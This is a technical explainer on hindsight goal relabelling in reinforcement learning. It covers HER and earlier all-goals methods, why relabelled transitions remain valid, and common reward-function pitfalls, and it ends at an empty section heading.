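# When Hindsight Goal Relabelling Produces Valid Training Samples

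## What is hindsight goal relabelling?

Hindsight goal relabelling is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns to act by trial and error. It takes experience the agent gathered while pursuing one goal and stores it as experience of pursuing another, usually one the agent happened to reach. Suppose a robot arm is meant to push a box to the edge of a table but leaves it in the middle. The same movements would have succeeded if the goal had been the middle, so the agent can store a second record of them with the middle as the goal.

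Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known form of the technique in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (HER). In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) call HER the ubiquitous relabelling method for tasks whose reward indicates only whether the agent reached the goal. The technique has also spread well beyond its first uses. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, applies the idea to robot models that take instructions in words.

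### States, actions and goals

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step, the agent takes an action a in the current state s, and the environment moves to a next state s', which may depend partly on chance. A number called the reward scores the step. The environment's dynamics are the probabilities P(s'|s,a) of each next state given the current state and action, and the agent usually does not know them. A transition is one step of experience (state, action, reward, next state), and an episode is a run of transitions from a starting state to a stopping point.

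A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The agent looks for the policy with the largest expected return, where the return is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount γ between 0 and 1 once for every step of delay. Discounting favours reaching a reward early. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, γ is 0.99, and a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17.

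In the goal-conditioned version of the problem, the agent also receives a goal g, called the commanded goal, at the start of the episode and keeps it until the end. The policy chooses an action based on both the state and the goal, and the reward for arriving in state s' also depends on the goal, written r(s',g). A common choice is 0 if s' satisfies the goal and −1 if it does not, so an agent does best by reaching the goal quickly and staying there.

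Many learning methods work through the action-value function Q(s,a,g). It gives the return to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and from then on acts as well as possible for goal g. An agent with an accurate Q has an easy life: it looks up the value of each available action and takes the highest. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates these values from single transitions. It starts from arbitrary numbers and, after each transition, makes this change:

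Q(s,a,g) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a,g) + α [ r(s',g) + γ max_b Q(s',b,g) ]

The expression in square brackets is a new estimate of the value, equal to the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action b available in the next state s'. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one. The maximum is over every action available in s', regardless of which one the agent took. Q-learning is therefore an off-policy method, meaning it can learn about one policy from actions chosen by another.

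### Why a learner with rare successes gets no signal

Discarding each transition after one use wastes experience. *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1992) introduced experience replay, in which the agent keeps its past transitions and trains on them repeatedly. The deep Q-network (DQN), a version of Q-learning that replaces the table of values with a neural network, made the practice standard. It stores every transition in a replay buffer and trains on small random batches from it.

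A replay buffer, however, contains only what the agent has already experienced. If only success earns a different reward, and the agent has not yet succeeded, every entry in the buffer has the same reward. Lin made the general point that the time needed to learn grows without limit as the chance of reaching the goal by luck shrinks. He addressed this by having a teacher demonstrate solutions.

Andrychowicz and colleagues built a toy task to isolate the problem. The state is a row of n bits, and action i flips bit i. Each episode lasts n steps and has a random starting row and a random target row. The reward is −1 at every step where the row differs from the target. A person would solve the task at once by flipping the bits that differ.

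The difficulty comes purely from the number of possible rows. With 13 bits there are 8,192 rows, and an episode visits at most 14 of them, so an agent that has learned nothing will hit its target at best about once in 585 episodes. With 50 bits there are about a million billion rows, and the odds fall to about one in 22 trillion. Every transition the agent sees then carries a reward of −1, and the Q-learning update drives all values toward −1/(1 − γ), which is −50 for the discount of 0.98 that Andrychowicz and colleagues used. When all the values are the same, the agent has no basis for choosing which bit to flip. Better exploration would not help much, because the agent already visits plenty of different states and there are too many to cover.

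One traditional remedy is to shape the reward so that the agent gets more of it for moving closer to the goal. This works in the bit-flipping task, where a reward that falls as the number of wrong bits rises leads the agent to the target. On the simulated robot-arm tasks in the same paper, the team tried a family of rewards based on the distance between object and target, and the agent solved none of the tasks with any of them, with or without relabelling. In some runs the arm learned to leave the box alone, because a clumsy push earned a lower reward than no push. The failure may be specific to those rewards and settings. Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) tested a similar set of robot tasks a year later in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, and HER did learn from distance-based rewards, though it still learned better from plain rewards of 0 and −1.

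### How Hindsight Experience Replay works

HER changes the goal but keeps the reward function, so it needs a way to find, for any state, a goal that the state satisfies. Andrychowicz and colleagues give each goal g a test f_g(s), which equals 1 if state s satisfies g and 0 otherwise. They also assume a mapping m from states to goals such that every state s satisfies the goal m(s), which is called the achieved goal of s.

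Such a mapping is usually easy to write. In the bit-flipping task, a goal is a complete row of bits, so m returns the state unchanged. If states are points (x, y) in a plane and a goal specifies only x, then m returns x. For the robot arm, the state includes the joint angles and velocities and the position of the box. A goal is a position for the box, with some tolerance, so m returns the box's position.

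With the mapping in hand, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Draw a starting state and a commanded goal g, and run the current policy for g through a whole episode, with some random actions mixed in for exploration.
2. Store each transition with the goal g and the reward r(s',g).
3. Choose one or more relabelled goals g' from the goals achieved in the episode.
4. For each transition, recompute the reward as r(s',g'). The state, the action and the next state stay as they were.
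5. Store the transition again, with g' and the new reward, alongside the original.
6. Train on random batches from the buffer with an off-policy method, and go back to step 1.

In Step 4, the learner must be able to compute the reward for a goal that nobody commanded. Plappert and colleagues built this ability into their published robot tasks, which report the desired and achieved goals separately at every time step and let the learner call the reward function with any goal.

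In a three-bit example, an untrained agent starts at 000 and the commanded goal is 111. The agent flips the first bit, then the second, then the first again, and ends at 010. The last column shows the result of relabelling, which replaces the goal 111 with the final state 010.

| State s | Action | Next state s' | Reward for 111 | Reward for 010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | flip bit 1 | 100 | −1 | −1 |
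| 100 | flip bit 2 | 110 | −1 | −1 |
| 110 | flip bit 1 | 010 | −1 | 0 |

All three transitions receive the same reward under the commanded goal. The last one receives a higher reward under 010, and repeated updates pass the difference back to the earlier steps through the term γ max_b Q(s',b,g'). The route was inefficient, since flipping only the second bit would have turned 000 into 010. This does not harm Q-learning, which uses each transition only for where the flip led and does not require the flip to have been the best choice.

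(The rewards in the table score the state in which the action arrives. Andrychowicz and colleagues do the same for their robot tasks, but write the bit-flipping reward as a score of the state *before* the action. Read literally, that formula would give the last row −1 as well, because the episode stops on arrival at 010.)

On the toy task, plain DQN solved only rows of up to 13 bits, while DQN with HER easily solved rows of up to 50. The network cannot have memorised its targets, because a buffer of a million transitions can hold only a tiny fraction of the possible 50-bit rows. It must have learned from the relabelled episodes how flips relate to goals in general, and applied this to targets it had never reached.

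### Choosing the relabelled goal

The simplest strategy, called "final" in the paper, replays the whole episode with the goal achieved in its last state. The "future" strategy gives each transition k goals, drawn at random from those achieved later in the same episode. Of the two other strategies, one draws goals from anywhere in the episode, before or after the transition, and the other draws from all the goals the agent has achieved so far in training.

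Andrychowicz and colleagues compared all four strategies on a simulated robot arm, which had to push a box, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and pick up and place a box. They trained it with DDPG, an off-policy algorithm related to DQN that handles continuous actions. Without HER, DDPG solved none of the three tasks. With HER, every strategy except drawing goals from the whole of training was nearly perfect on pushing and pick-and-place. Only "future" was nearly perfect on sliding, and it did best with k at 4 or 8. At k = 4, four fifths of the buffer is relabelled experience. Performance declined above 8, which they attributed to the shrinking share of transitions that keep their commanded goal. They also ran the pick-and-place policy on a physical robot, where it succeeded in 2 of 5 trials, and in 5 of 5 after they retrained it with noise in its observations.

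One advantage of drawing goals from the agent's own episodes is that their difficulty increases as the agent improves. Early in training, the agent reaches easy goals and so practises on them. As the policy improves, its episodes end in states that are harder to reach, and those become the new practice goals.

No strategy is best everywhere. In *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning*, Vazaios, Brugger and colleagues (2025) revisited the 50-bit task with AlphaZero, a method that plans by searching a tree of possible moves. Four "future" goals per transition again worked best. The "final" strategy did not work, which they attribute to a penalty at every step that left the relabelled episodes with almost the same total return as the originals. In another of their tasks, finding equations that fit a table of measurements, "future" was unavailable because only the last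 state of an episode is a complete equation.

### From 1993 to 2017

Learning about goals other than the commanded one is a much older idea than HER. Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, presented a method called DG-learning for agents whose goal keeps changing, such as a delivery robot that gets a new destination after each drop. She set it out again the same year in *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*. The method keeps a table DG(s,a,g) of the expected number of steps from s to g when the agent starts with action a, and updates it much as Q-learning does:

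DG(s,a,g) ← (1 − α) DG(s,a,g) + α [ 1 + min_b DG(s',b,g) ]

Kaelbling's addition was to make this update after every step for *all* goals in the table, not just the one the agent was seeking. An agent on its way to the kitchen therefore also learns about getting to the garage. She reported that the agent learned to reach changing goals with about a tenth of the data that ordinary Q-learning needed. *Many-Goals Reinforcement Learning* (Veeriah, Oh and Singh, 2018) writes the same idea in Q-learning form, as the update given earlier, repeated for each goal g.

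The amount of computation grows with the number of goals, and Kaelbling already suggested updating only a sample of them when the full set was too large. A table is also limited because it holds a separate entry for each goal, so learning about one goal does not change the entries for another. Kaelbling noted that the extra updates would not speed up learning for the goal the agent was currently pursuing.

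In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) removed the second limitation by training a single neural network that takes both the state and the goal as input. What the network learns about one goal then carries over to similar goals. In the video game Ms. Pacman, where each pellet was a goal, they trained such a network on the values for 29 pellets and found that it could estimate the values for other pellets. They also trained networks directly with Q-learning, pairing each stored transition with a randomly chosen goal, which is effectively relabelling, though they did not call it that.

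In 2017, HER introduced the idea of taking goals from the episode itself, which guarantees that each goal matches the row of bits produced by at least one transition. A goal picked at random from a million billion possible rows would almost never match the row a given transition produced, so the recomputed reward would still be −1. Because the network shares its weights across goals, training on the relabelled goals also helps it reach the commanded goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that HER learned much better than plain DDPG even when every episode had the same target.

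Kaelbling's original plan of updating every goal has recently become computationally practical again. Matthews and colleagues use a network that outputs the values for all goals at once. On a game with 512 goals, training this way was only 34% slower than training on one goal at a time. Relabelling each transition 512 times would have been 264 times slower still.

All of these methods train the agent on goals it was not pursuing at the time. The agent was trying to reach 111 when it flipped those bits, and it chose every action with 111 as its input, but the buffer entry for 010 looks exactly like that of an agent that was trying to reach 010. Kaelbling thought the goal was "relevant only for bookkeeping purposes". Why is it valid to record g' as the goal if the agent never pursued it?

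## Why can experience gathered for one goal count as experience of another?

The goal affects which action the agent takes but not how the environment responds to that action. If a robot arm pushes a box to the left, the box slides just as far whether the target was on the left or the right. Andrychowicz and colleagues give a similar one-sentence justification for relabelling, which requires the learning method to be off-policy. Their justification assumes one thing about the dynamics and another about the reward, and a derivation shows where each assumption is needed. The derivation also reveals a condition on how the learner picks the new goal.

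### Putting the goal into the state

In a goal-conditioned task, the reward depends on the goal as well as the state. Including the goal in the state turns the task into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021) does this by treating each pair (s,g) as a single state. An action a takes the agent from (s,g) to (s',g) with probability P(s'|s,a) and earns the reward r(s',g). The goal g stays the same because the agent keeps it for the whole episode. (Blier and Ollivier compute the reward from s, the state the agent leaves, which shifts each reward by one step and does not affect the argument.) *A tale of two goals* (2025) uses the same setup but also lets the goal determine which states end the episode.

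The pairs (s,g) of state and goal form an ordinary decision process. A goal-conditioned policy is a policy that takes the whole pair as its input, and Q(s,a,g) is the value of taking action a in the state (s,g). Q-learning with goals is therefore ordinary Q-learning on a larger set of states, and the same guarantee applies. If the learner keeps its values in a table, the correct values are the only ones that the updates leave unchanged on average.

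We can picture a separate copy of the environment for each goal. A corridor with five cells and five possible goals gives 25 cell-goal pairs, which form five copies of the corridor that differ only in which cell earns the higher reward. No action leads from one copy to another. Relabelling moves a transition from the copy where it happened to another, so we need to know whether the same transition could have happened there, and how often.

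### Where the two assumptions come in

Suppose an agent pursuing goal g takes action a in state s and arrives in s'. Hindsight relabelling stores this step under a different goal g'. To see what that requires, first let the dynamics depend on the goal, written as P(s'|s,a,g).

1. The environment produced s' with probability P(s'|s,a,g).
2. The dynamics do not depend on the goal, so P(s'|s,a,g) = P(s'|s,a) = P(s'|s,a,g'). This line uses the assumption about the dynamics. An agent pursuing g' would have arrived in s' with the same probability, had it taken the same action in the same state.
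3. The reward is a fixed function of the next state and the goal, so the learner can compute r(s',g') afterwards, and the result is the reward that an agent pursuing g' would have received. This line uses the assumption about the reward.
4. The new record therefore starts in (s,g'), has the action a and the reward r(s',g'), and ends in (s',g'). The task with goal g' could have produced every part of it.

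A record like this is a *valid transition*, meaning a relabelled transition whose reward and next state follow the same probability distribution as if action a had been taken in state s in the task with goal g'.

Rauber, Mutz and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Policy Gradients*, state both assumptions explicitly. They assume that the reward is known for every combination of state and goal, and that the next state is independent of the goal once the state and action are given. Their formula for the probability of a whole episode makes the second assumption easy to see:

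p(s₁) · π(a₁|s₁,g) · P(s₂|s₁,a₁) · π(a₂|s₂,g) · P(s₃|s₂,a₂) · …

The goal appears in every factor that describes the agent but in none that describes the environment, so relabelling does not change the one environment factor in a single transition.

*Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) extends the argument to agents that receive observations, such as camera images, instead of the full state. The extension works if the current observation contains everything that affects the next one. Otherwise, the agent's earlier actions, which depended on the original goal, can affect what happens next in ways that the record leaves out.

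### From one transition to a dataset

A buffer can be misleading even if every transition in it is possible under its new goal. Q-learning estimates an action's value by averaging over the outcomes it has seen, so those outcomes have to appear in the right proportions. A *valid dataset* is a set of relabelled transitions in which, for each state s, action a and new goal g', the next states follow P(s'|s,a), apart from sampling error.

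Whether the two assumptions deliver this depends on how the learner picks g'. Let d(s,g) be the share of the agent's steps that it spends in state s while pursuing goal g, and let π(a|s,g) be its policy. Let c(g'|s,a,g) be the probability that the learner picks g' as the new goal. The next state s' does not appear in c, which means that the learner picks the goal without looking at the outcome. The share of the dataset made up of entries with a particular s, a, s' and g' is then

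Σ_g d(s,g) π(a|s,g) P(s'|s,a) c(g'|s,a,g) = P(s'|s,a) · μ(s,a,g'),

where μ(s,a,g') stands for Σ_g d(s,g) π(a|s,g) c(g'|s,a,g). The dynamics come out of the sum because they do not contain g. Everything left inside is free of s', because neither the policy nor the picking rule depends on it. Among the entries with a given s, a and g', the next states therefore follow P(s'|s,a), and the dataset is valid. Blier and Ollivier use the same factorisation in their analysis of HER.

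The rule for picking goals can use the state, the action, the commanded goal and anything that happened earlier in the episode, since none of these gives extra information about s' once s and a are known. It can also ignore all of them and draw goals from a list. This proof does not hold if the rule uses s' or anything that came after it, as HER's usual strategies do. A later section discusses whether that matters.

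### Why the policy may depend on the goal

The factor μ contains all the influence that the commanded goal had on the agent's behaviour and on where the episode started. This factor determines how often a combination of state, action and goal appears in the data, but does not affect what follows the action. It would therefore do no harm if, for example, a robot started near the door whenever its goal was in the garden.

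An uneven μ still causes problems. If the policy never takes some action in some state, relabelling cannot supply the missing experience, because it changes only the goals. Blier and Ollivier therefore require an exploration policy that gives every action a nonzero probability in every state. The weighting also matters more for a neural network than for a table, because a network usually cannot fit every value exactly, and μ determines which errors count most in training. As the policy improves, μ shifts, which changes how much each error counts.

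Q-learning can train on actions that an agent pursuing g' would never have chosen, because the action is an input to Q(s,a,g'). The stored transition supplies only the consequence of a, and the update estimates the value of what follows by taking the maximum over next actions b.

Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*, bring this out by comparing Q-learning with V-learning, which estimates the value V(s,g) of being in a state and following the policy for g. The action is not an input to V, so a V-learner has to average over the actions that the policy would take. The probability of moving from s to s' becomes

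Σ_a π(a|s,g) P(s'|s,a),

which brings the goal back in through the policy. Step 2 of the derivation then fails even though the environment ignores the goal. A Q-learner can attach any goal to a transition after the fact, while a V-learner needs transitions that the agent gathered for the goal they carry. (Some other methods also need more than a valid one-step sample, as a later section explains.)

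### An example with five cells

For example, an agent might move along a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 4. The action "right" moves it one cell to the right with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it in place. The actions "left" and "stay" always work. The reward is 0 if the agent ends a step in the goal cell and −1 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.9, and an episode continues after the agent reaches its goal.

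An agent with goal 4 is in cell 2, chooses right, and arrives in cell 3. The Q-learning target, which is the expression in square brackets in the update rule, is r(s',g') + 0.9 max_b Q(s',b,g'). This example assumes that the learner's values for later steps are already correct, so that the arithmetic is easy to check.

If the goal is cell 3, the agent has reached it, so the reward is 0. The agent can stay there and keep receiving 0, so the target is 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.

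For goal 0, the agent has moved the wrong way, and the reward is −1. The best plan from cell 3 is to go left three times, for rewards of −1, −1 and 0. This plan is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9, so the target is −1 + 0.9 × (−1.9) = −2.71.

For the commanded goal, 4, the reward is also −1. The agent is one cell away, but its next move right may fail, so cell 3 is worth about −0.24. The target is −1.22.

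One step has thus produced three different training targets, and only the first required the agent to succeed at anything. A single target does not give the value of going right, because the move sometimes fails and leaves the agent in cell 2. The table therefore also includes the target for a failed move and averages the two.

| Goal | Target if the agent reaches cell 3 | Target if it stays in cell 2 | Average, weighted 0.8 and 0.2 |
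|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.22 | −2.29 | −1.43 |
| 3 | 0 | −1.22 | −0.24 |
| 0 | −2.71 | −1.90 | −2.55 |

The last column gives the true values of going right from cell 2. For goal 0, the true value of going left is −1, so the learner can work out that right is the wrong direction from the steps of an agent that was heading for cell 4. (It would still need some experience of going left to find out that left is better.)

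The weights of 0.8 and 0.2 are the same in every row, as a valid dataset requires. If the learner dropped the failed moves under goal 3, every remaining transition would still be possible, but the average for goal 3 would be 0 instead of −0.24.

### Updating every goal at once

Training on every goal after every step is the surest way to avoid picking goals by their outcomes. Kaelbling's 1993 method does this, and she tested it in a domain where actions had uncertain results, which the derivation allows. For navigation on a two-dimensional map, *Scaling All-Goals Updates in Reinforcement Learning Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) used one image-processing network to output the values for all positions together, which avoided computing a separate update for each position.

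Matthews and colleagues generalise the idea to any finite list of goals with a method called Learning Everything all at Once (LEO). A conventional goal-conditioned network takes a state and a goal and outputs one value per action. LEO's network takes only the state and outputs a table with a row for each goal and a column for each action. The agent acts by looking up the row for its commanded goal and taking the action with the highest value. It learns by computing the reward in the next state s' for every goal, forming a Q-learning target for each row, and updating all the rows in one pass. This update uses s, a and s' but not the commanded goal, so it needs no relabelling.

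The team tested LEO on a version of Craftax, a survival and dungeon game that generates a new world for every episode. Its 512 goals include holding five pieces of wood, standing next to a furnace, making a diamond pickaxe and reaching a given dungeon level. A program can check each goal from a single observation, which satisfies the assumption about the reward. LEO also does not need HER's mapping from a state to the single goal it achieves, which Craftax lacks because one state can satisfy many goals at once. However, the proof assumes that the agent sees the full state, and Craftax shows it only part of the world.

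#### What LEO gained

On the full game, LEO had a clearly higher average success rate than PPO, PQN, and PQN with HER. PPO (a widely used algorithm) and PQN (the form of deep Q-learning on which LEO is built) learned only from commanded goals and did poorly. Adding HER to PQN helped slightly, though this result may understate what HER can do, since the team chose HER's relabelling settings on a smaller version of the game.

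The ranking was different on that smaller version, Craftax-Classic, which has 136 goals. LEO beat plain PQN but lost to PQN with HER, and PPO did relatively well. To find out why, the team trained agents on random subsets of the full game's goals. PPO got steadily worse as the number of goals increased, while LEO levelled off beyond about 150. With few goals, an agent pursues each one often enough to learn it directly, so it gains less from experience gathered for the others.

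In the main experiments, the agent pursued only goals that it had already come across. Without this restriction, the agent also received goals it could not reach. All the methods then did worse on the full game, but LEO's lead grew. An episode spent on an impossible goal still contains valid transitions for hundreds of other goals.

None of these comparisons includes relabelling each transition separately for all 512 goals, which was far too slow. The experiments therefore do not show whether LEO's compact network learns as much from each transition as separate relabelling would.

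#### Where it hurts

LEO often did worse than the conventional methods on easy goals. Matthews and colleagues attribute this to LEO's network, which does not receive the commanded goal and has to spread its capacity over all 512 goals. A conventional network can devote all its computation to the goal it is given.

Their remedy, Dual LEO, trains a conventional network alongside the LEO network on the same experience. In one version, the agent acts on a weighted average of the two networks' values, with a weight of 0.3 on LEO. In Craftax-Classic, for example, the LEO network learned early, but clumsily, to hold a piece of coal. This gave the conventional network successful examples to learn from, and it went on to master the goal, which it never achieved when trained alone. A second version uses LEO to guide a PPO agent, and had the best average success rate of all the methods on both games.

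The average conceals a wide spread. The table gives success rates for the weighted-average version of Dual LEO after a billion steps of training.

| Goal | Craftax-Classic (136 goals) | Craftax (512 goals) |
|---|---|---|
| Hold 1 piece of wood | 100% | 100% |
| Make a stone pickaxe | 91% | 87% |
| Hold 1 piece of coal | 98% | 57% |
| Hold 3 pieces of coal | 86% | 7% |
| Stand next to a diamond | 34–36% | 1–2% |
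| Make an iron pickaxe | 0% | 0% |

In the full game, the agent reached the first dungeon level below the surface in 20% of attempts and never reached the second. Its success rate remained at zero for a large share of the 512 goals. All-goals updating lets the agent learn more from the states it visits, but can do little for a goal whose prerequisites it has never met.

Training could still be unstable when the data was valid. LEO learns mostly from actions chosen for other goals, and its value estimates frequently diverged until the team limited them to between 0 and 1, the range of possible returns in this version of the game.

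LEO needs a finite list of goals, but a grid can sometimes approximate a continuous range. In two mazes where a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a point on the floor, each point on a grid covering the floor served as a goal. LEO beat all the alternatives on the smaller maze and roughly matched HER on the larger one. Because the robot's actions are continuous, the agent also needs a policy network with an output for every goal, and updating that network cut training speed by about 70%. A grid would be impractical for goals with many dimensions, such as the full pose of a robot.

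Computing 512 rewards per step is fast in Craftax, but it would not be if each one required a slow simulation or a person's judgement. The team therefore tried updating only a random fraction of the goals at each step. LEO's success rate fell smoothly as the fraction shrank, whereas Dual LEO did about as well with 60% of the goals as with all of them. Picking the goals at random keeps the dataset valid, so a learner can use fewer rewards without biasing what it learns.

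## What must be true of the reward?

The proof needs the reward to be a fixed function of the next state and the goal. In practice, this comes down to three requirements:

1. The learner can compute the reward for any goal it might write in, including goals that nobody commanded.
2. The computation needs nothing beyond the goal and what the transition records.
3. The same transition and goal give the same reward whenever the learner computes it.

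The reward function may also use the starting state and the action, since a transition records both. It can therefore penalize a robot for the energy each movement uses.

Some environments can't compute a reward after the fact. Scilab-RL's *Add environment to MakeDictObs wrapper* gives the example of MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Before using HER, the Scilab-RL developers add a function that computes the reward in a wrapper, a layer of code around the environment.

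### The rules in Gymnasium-Robotics

Gymnasium-Robotics, a library of simulated robot tasks, turns these requirements into rules for programmers. According to the Farama Foundation's *Multi-goal API*, the environment must provide a function, compute_reward, which takes an achieved goal, a desired goal and a dictionary of extra information named info. After every step, this equality must hold:

reward = compute_reward(achieved_goal, desired_goal, info)

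The achieved goal here belongs to the state in which the step ended, so the function plays the role of r(s',g).

Suppose the environment subtracts 5 for a collision, but compute_reward omits the penalty. Original transitions would include the penalty and relabelled ones would not, so the learner would underestimate the penalty for a collision. The equality rules this out. The programmer can record the collision in info and have compute_reward subtract the penalty. The Farama Foundation allows such additions as long as they do not depend on the goal.

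The equality tests only the commanded goal, however. A faulty compute_reward might ignore the goal it receives and read the environment's current goal instead. It would pass the check after every step and then return wrong rewards for relabelled transitions. A stronger test would try several substitute goals with known rewards, and try them again after the environment has started a new episode. CERN's *Additional Interfaces*, which documents a similar design, requires that compute_reward have no side effects and give the same result on every call with the same arguments. (Both interfaces also have functions that decide whether an episode has ended, which a later section covers.)

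### When the reward depends on the past

In a version of the five-cell corridor, cell 0 holds a key and cell 4 has a locked door. The goal is to fetch the key and then open the door, but the state records only the agent's cell. Two agents step from cell 3 to cell 4, and only one has been to cell 0 to fetch the key. The correct reward is 0 for that agent and −1 for the other, but their transitions are identical, so no function of the next state and the goal can be correct for both.

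If half of the arrivals in the data had the key, Q-learning would average the two rewards and assign −0.5 to every arrival, so an agent without the key would have no reason to turn back for it.

Adding the missing information to the state fixes this. If the state includes whether the agent holds the key, "cell 3 with key" and "cell 3 without key" become different states, and the reward again depends only on what the transition records. Similarly, if the agent must be at the door at exactly step 10, the state has to include the step count.

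*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen et al., 2020) gives a general method for building such markers. A reward machine is a small diagram of stages, with rules for moving between them and for the reward at each stage. In the paper's main example, a robot must bring coffee to an office. The machine stays in stage 0 until the robot picks up coffee, then moves to stage 1, where arriving at the office earns a reward of 1. A labelling function detects relevant events, such as picking up coffee, from each transition. The reward depends on history if the state is only the robot's position s, but not if the state is the pair (s,u) of position and stage.

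The stage can then be relabelled too, like a goal. Toro Icarte and colleagues do this with counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). After each step, CRM works out the reward and the next stage for every stage the machine could have been in. If the robot enters the office without coffee, CRM also stores a version of that step in which the robot has coffee and earns the reward. The robot has therefore already learned the way to the office by the time it first finds coffee.

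Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning with CRM converges to an optimal policy if the values are stored in a table and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Their proof relies on the next states in the added experience still following P(s'|s,a). A relabelled dataset is valid for the same reason.

When a goal with stages is relabelled, the stored stage marker may be wrong for the new goal. Suppose the commanded goal was "visit cell 0, then cell 4" and the relabelled goal is "visit cell 1, then cell 4". A stored marker for "first stop done" means that the agent visited cell 0, not cell 1. The learner has to run the machine again from the start of the episode with the new goal, or train on every stage as CRM does.

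In *Do It for HER*, Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) combine CRM with HER. In one example, a warehouse robot must pick up a box in one place and deliver it to another. They write the task as a logical formula that fixes the order of the steps and contains the positions as numbers, which HER can relabel. On simulated control tasks with complex goals, the combination did better than CRM alone.

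A reward machine has a finite number of stages, so it cannot keep an unlimited count of how often the agent has visited a place. It also depends on the labelling function. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) requires the labels to preserve enough of the history to determine the reward, and studies what happens when they are noisy. If a detector misses the robot picking up the key, the marker stays wrong, and so does every reward that depends on it.

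### When the reward function is still changing

Some systems learn the reward function while the agent trains, so the rewards already in the buffer go out of date. In *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a person repeatedly picks the better of two short clips of the agent's behaviour. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and its output serves as the reward. Earlier systems of this kind trained the agent only on fresh experience, which avoids stale rewards but needs far more data. PEBBLE keeps the old experience and recomputes every reward in the buffer each time the reward model changes.

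*Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests what happens without this step. The method starts with poor-quality behaviour and gives all of it a reward of zero. Normally, the reward model later replaces the zeros. When the researchers left them in place, a simulated walking robot performed worse. The test covers a single task, and the zeros were a crude guess from the start, so it provides little evidence of how much harm a slightly outdated reward model would do.

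Recomputing rewards for the whole buffer is still a common fix. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for a traffic controller whose reward model learns from a language model's preferences. In *GoalLadder* (2025), the target changes during training as the system finds images that better match the task. The system updates the target and recomputes the rewards only periodically, so that a mistaken change of target does not disrupt training.

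With a learned image encoder, the stored *goal* can become outdated as well as the reward. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a short list of numbers, called a code. *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2018) presents RIG, a method that rewards a robot for making the code of its camera image close to the code of the goal. RIG continues to train the encoder while the robot learns. Each time it draws a transition from the buffer, it encodes the images again and computes a new reward. But the buffer stores the goals as codes, which may come from an earlier version of the encoder.

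Suppose the encoder maps a box in the middle of the table to the code 2.0, and after further training maps it to 2.6. A relabelled transition ends with the box in the middle, which is also the goal.

| What the learner does | Code of next state | Code of goal | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computes the reward when storing the transition | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Later encodes the state again, but keeps the goal's code | 2.6 | 2.0 | −0.6 |
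| Later encodes both again | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0 |

The reward of −0.6 is correct for the goal "reach code 2.0". But that code no longer represents the middle of the table, so the transition no longer provides the example of success that relabelling was meant to create. Storing the goal as an image and re-encoding it would solve this, but would take more memory and computation.

RIG worked well despite this weakness. On a physical robot arm, it pushed a puck to within 4.5 cm of the target on average, compared with 14.9 cm for a version of HER that compared raw pixels. RIG also replaces half of the stored goals with newly drawn codes at replay, which reduces its reliance on old codes.

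Stable-Baselines3's widely used version of HER recomputes the reward only for relabelled transitions, according to *Source code for stable_baselines3.her.her_replay_buffer*. With the default settings, these make up four fifths of each training batch, and the rest keep the rewards they had when the agent collected them. Anyone who uses this version with a changing reward model has to update those older rewards separately.

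Even with fresh rewards throughout, the learner is chasing a moving target. The convergence guarantee for Q-learning applies only once the reward function has stopped changing. (Rewards that come from a language or vision model's judgement bring problems of their own, which a later section discusses.)

### When part of the reward belongs to the old goal

A reward often has several parts, and it is easy to recompute one and copy the others. Suppose the corridor agent also receives a bonus of 10 for arriving at its commanded goal and an energy penalty of 0.1 for each move. The program saves the bonus and the penalty in `info`. An agent whose goal is cell 4 moves from cell 3 to cell 4, and the learner relabels the step with cell 2 as the goal.

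| Part of the reward | Commanded goal 4 | Goal 2, with info copied | Goal 2, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the goal or not | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Arrival bonus | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Energy | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Total | 9.9 | 8.9 | −1.1 |

An agent in cell 2 with goal 2 should stay there and collect 0 at every step. The faulty data make moving right twice appear to earn −1.1 + 0.9 × 8.9 = 6.91 if both moves succeed, so the agent learns to walk away from its goal.

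The rule that info must not depend on the goal prevents this error. The energy cost can stay in info because it would be the same under any goal, but compute_reward must calculate the bonus from the new goal. It must do the same for any other term that uses the commanded goal, such as a bonus for getting closer to the target.

The opposite mistake is to lose a part of the reward that should have been copied. By default, Stable-Baselines3 passes an empty `info` to `compute_reward` when it relabels, because copying the real one can slow training. A reward function that looks up the energy penalty there will either crash or, if it treats a missing value as zero, leave the penalty out of the relabelled rewards. Setting `copy_info_dict` to `True` fixes this.

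### When the learner calls the wrong task's reward code

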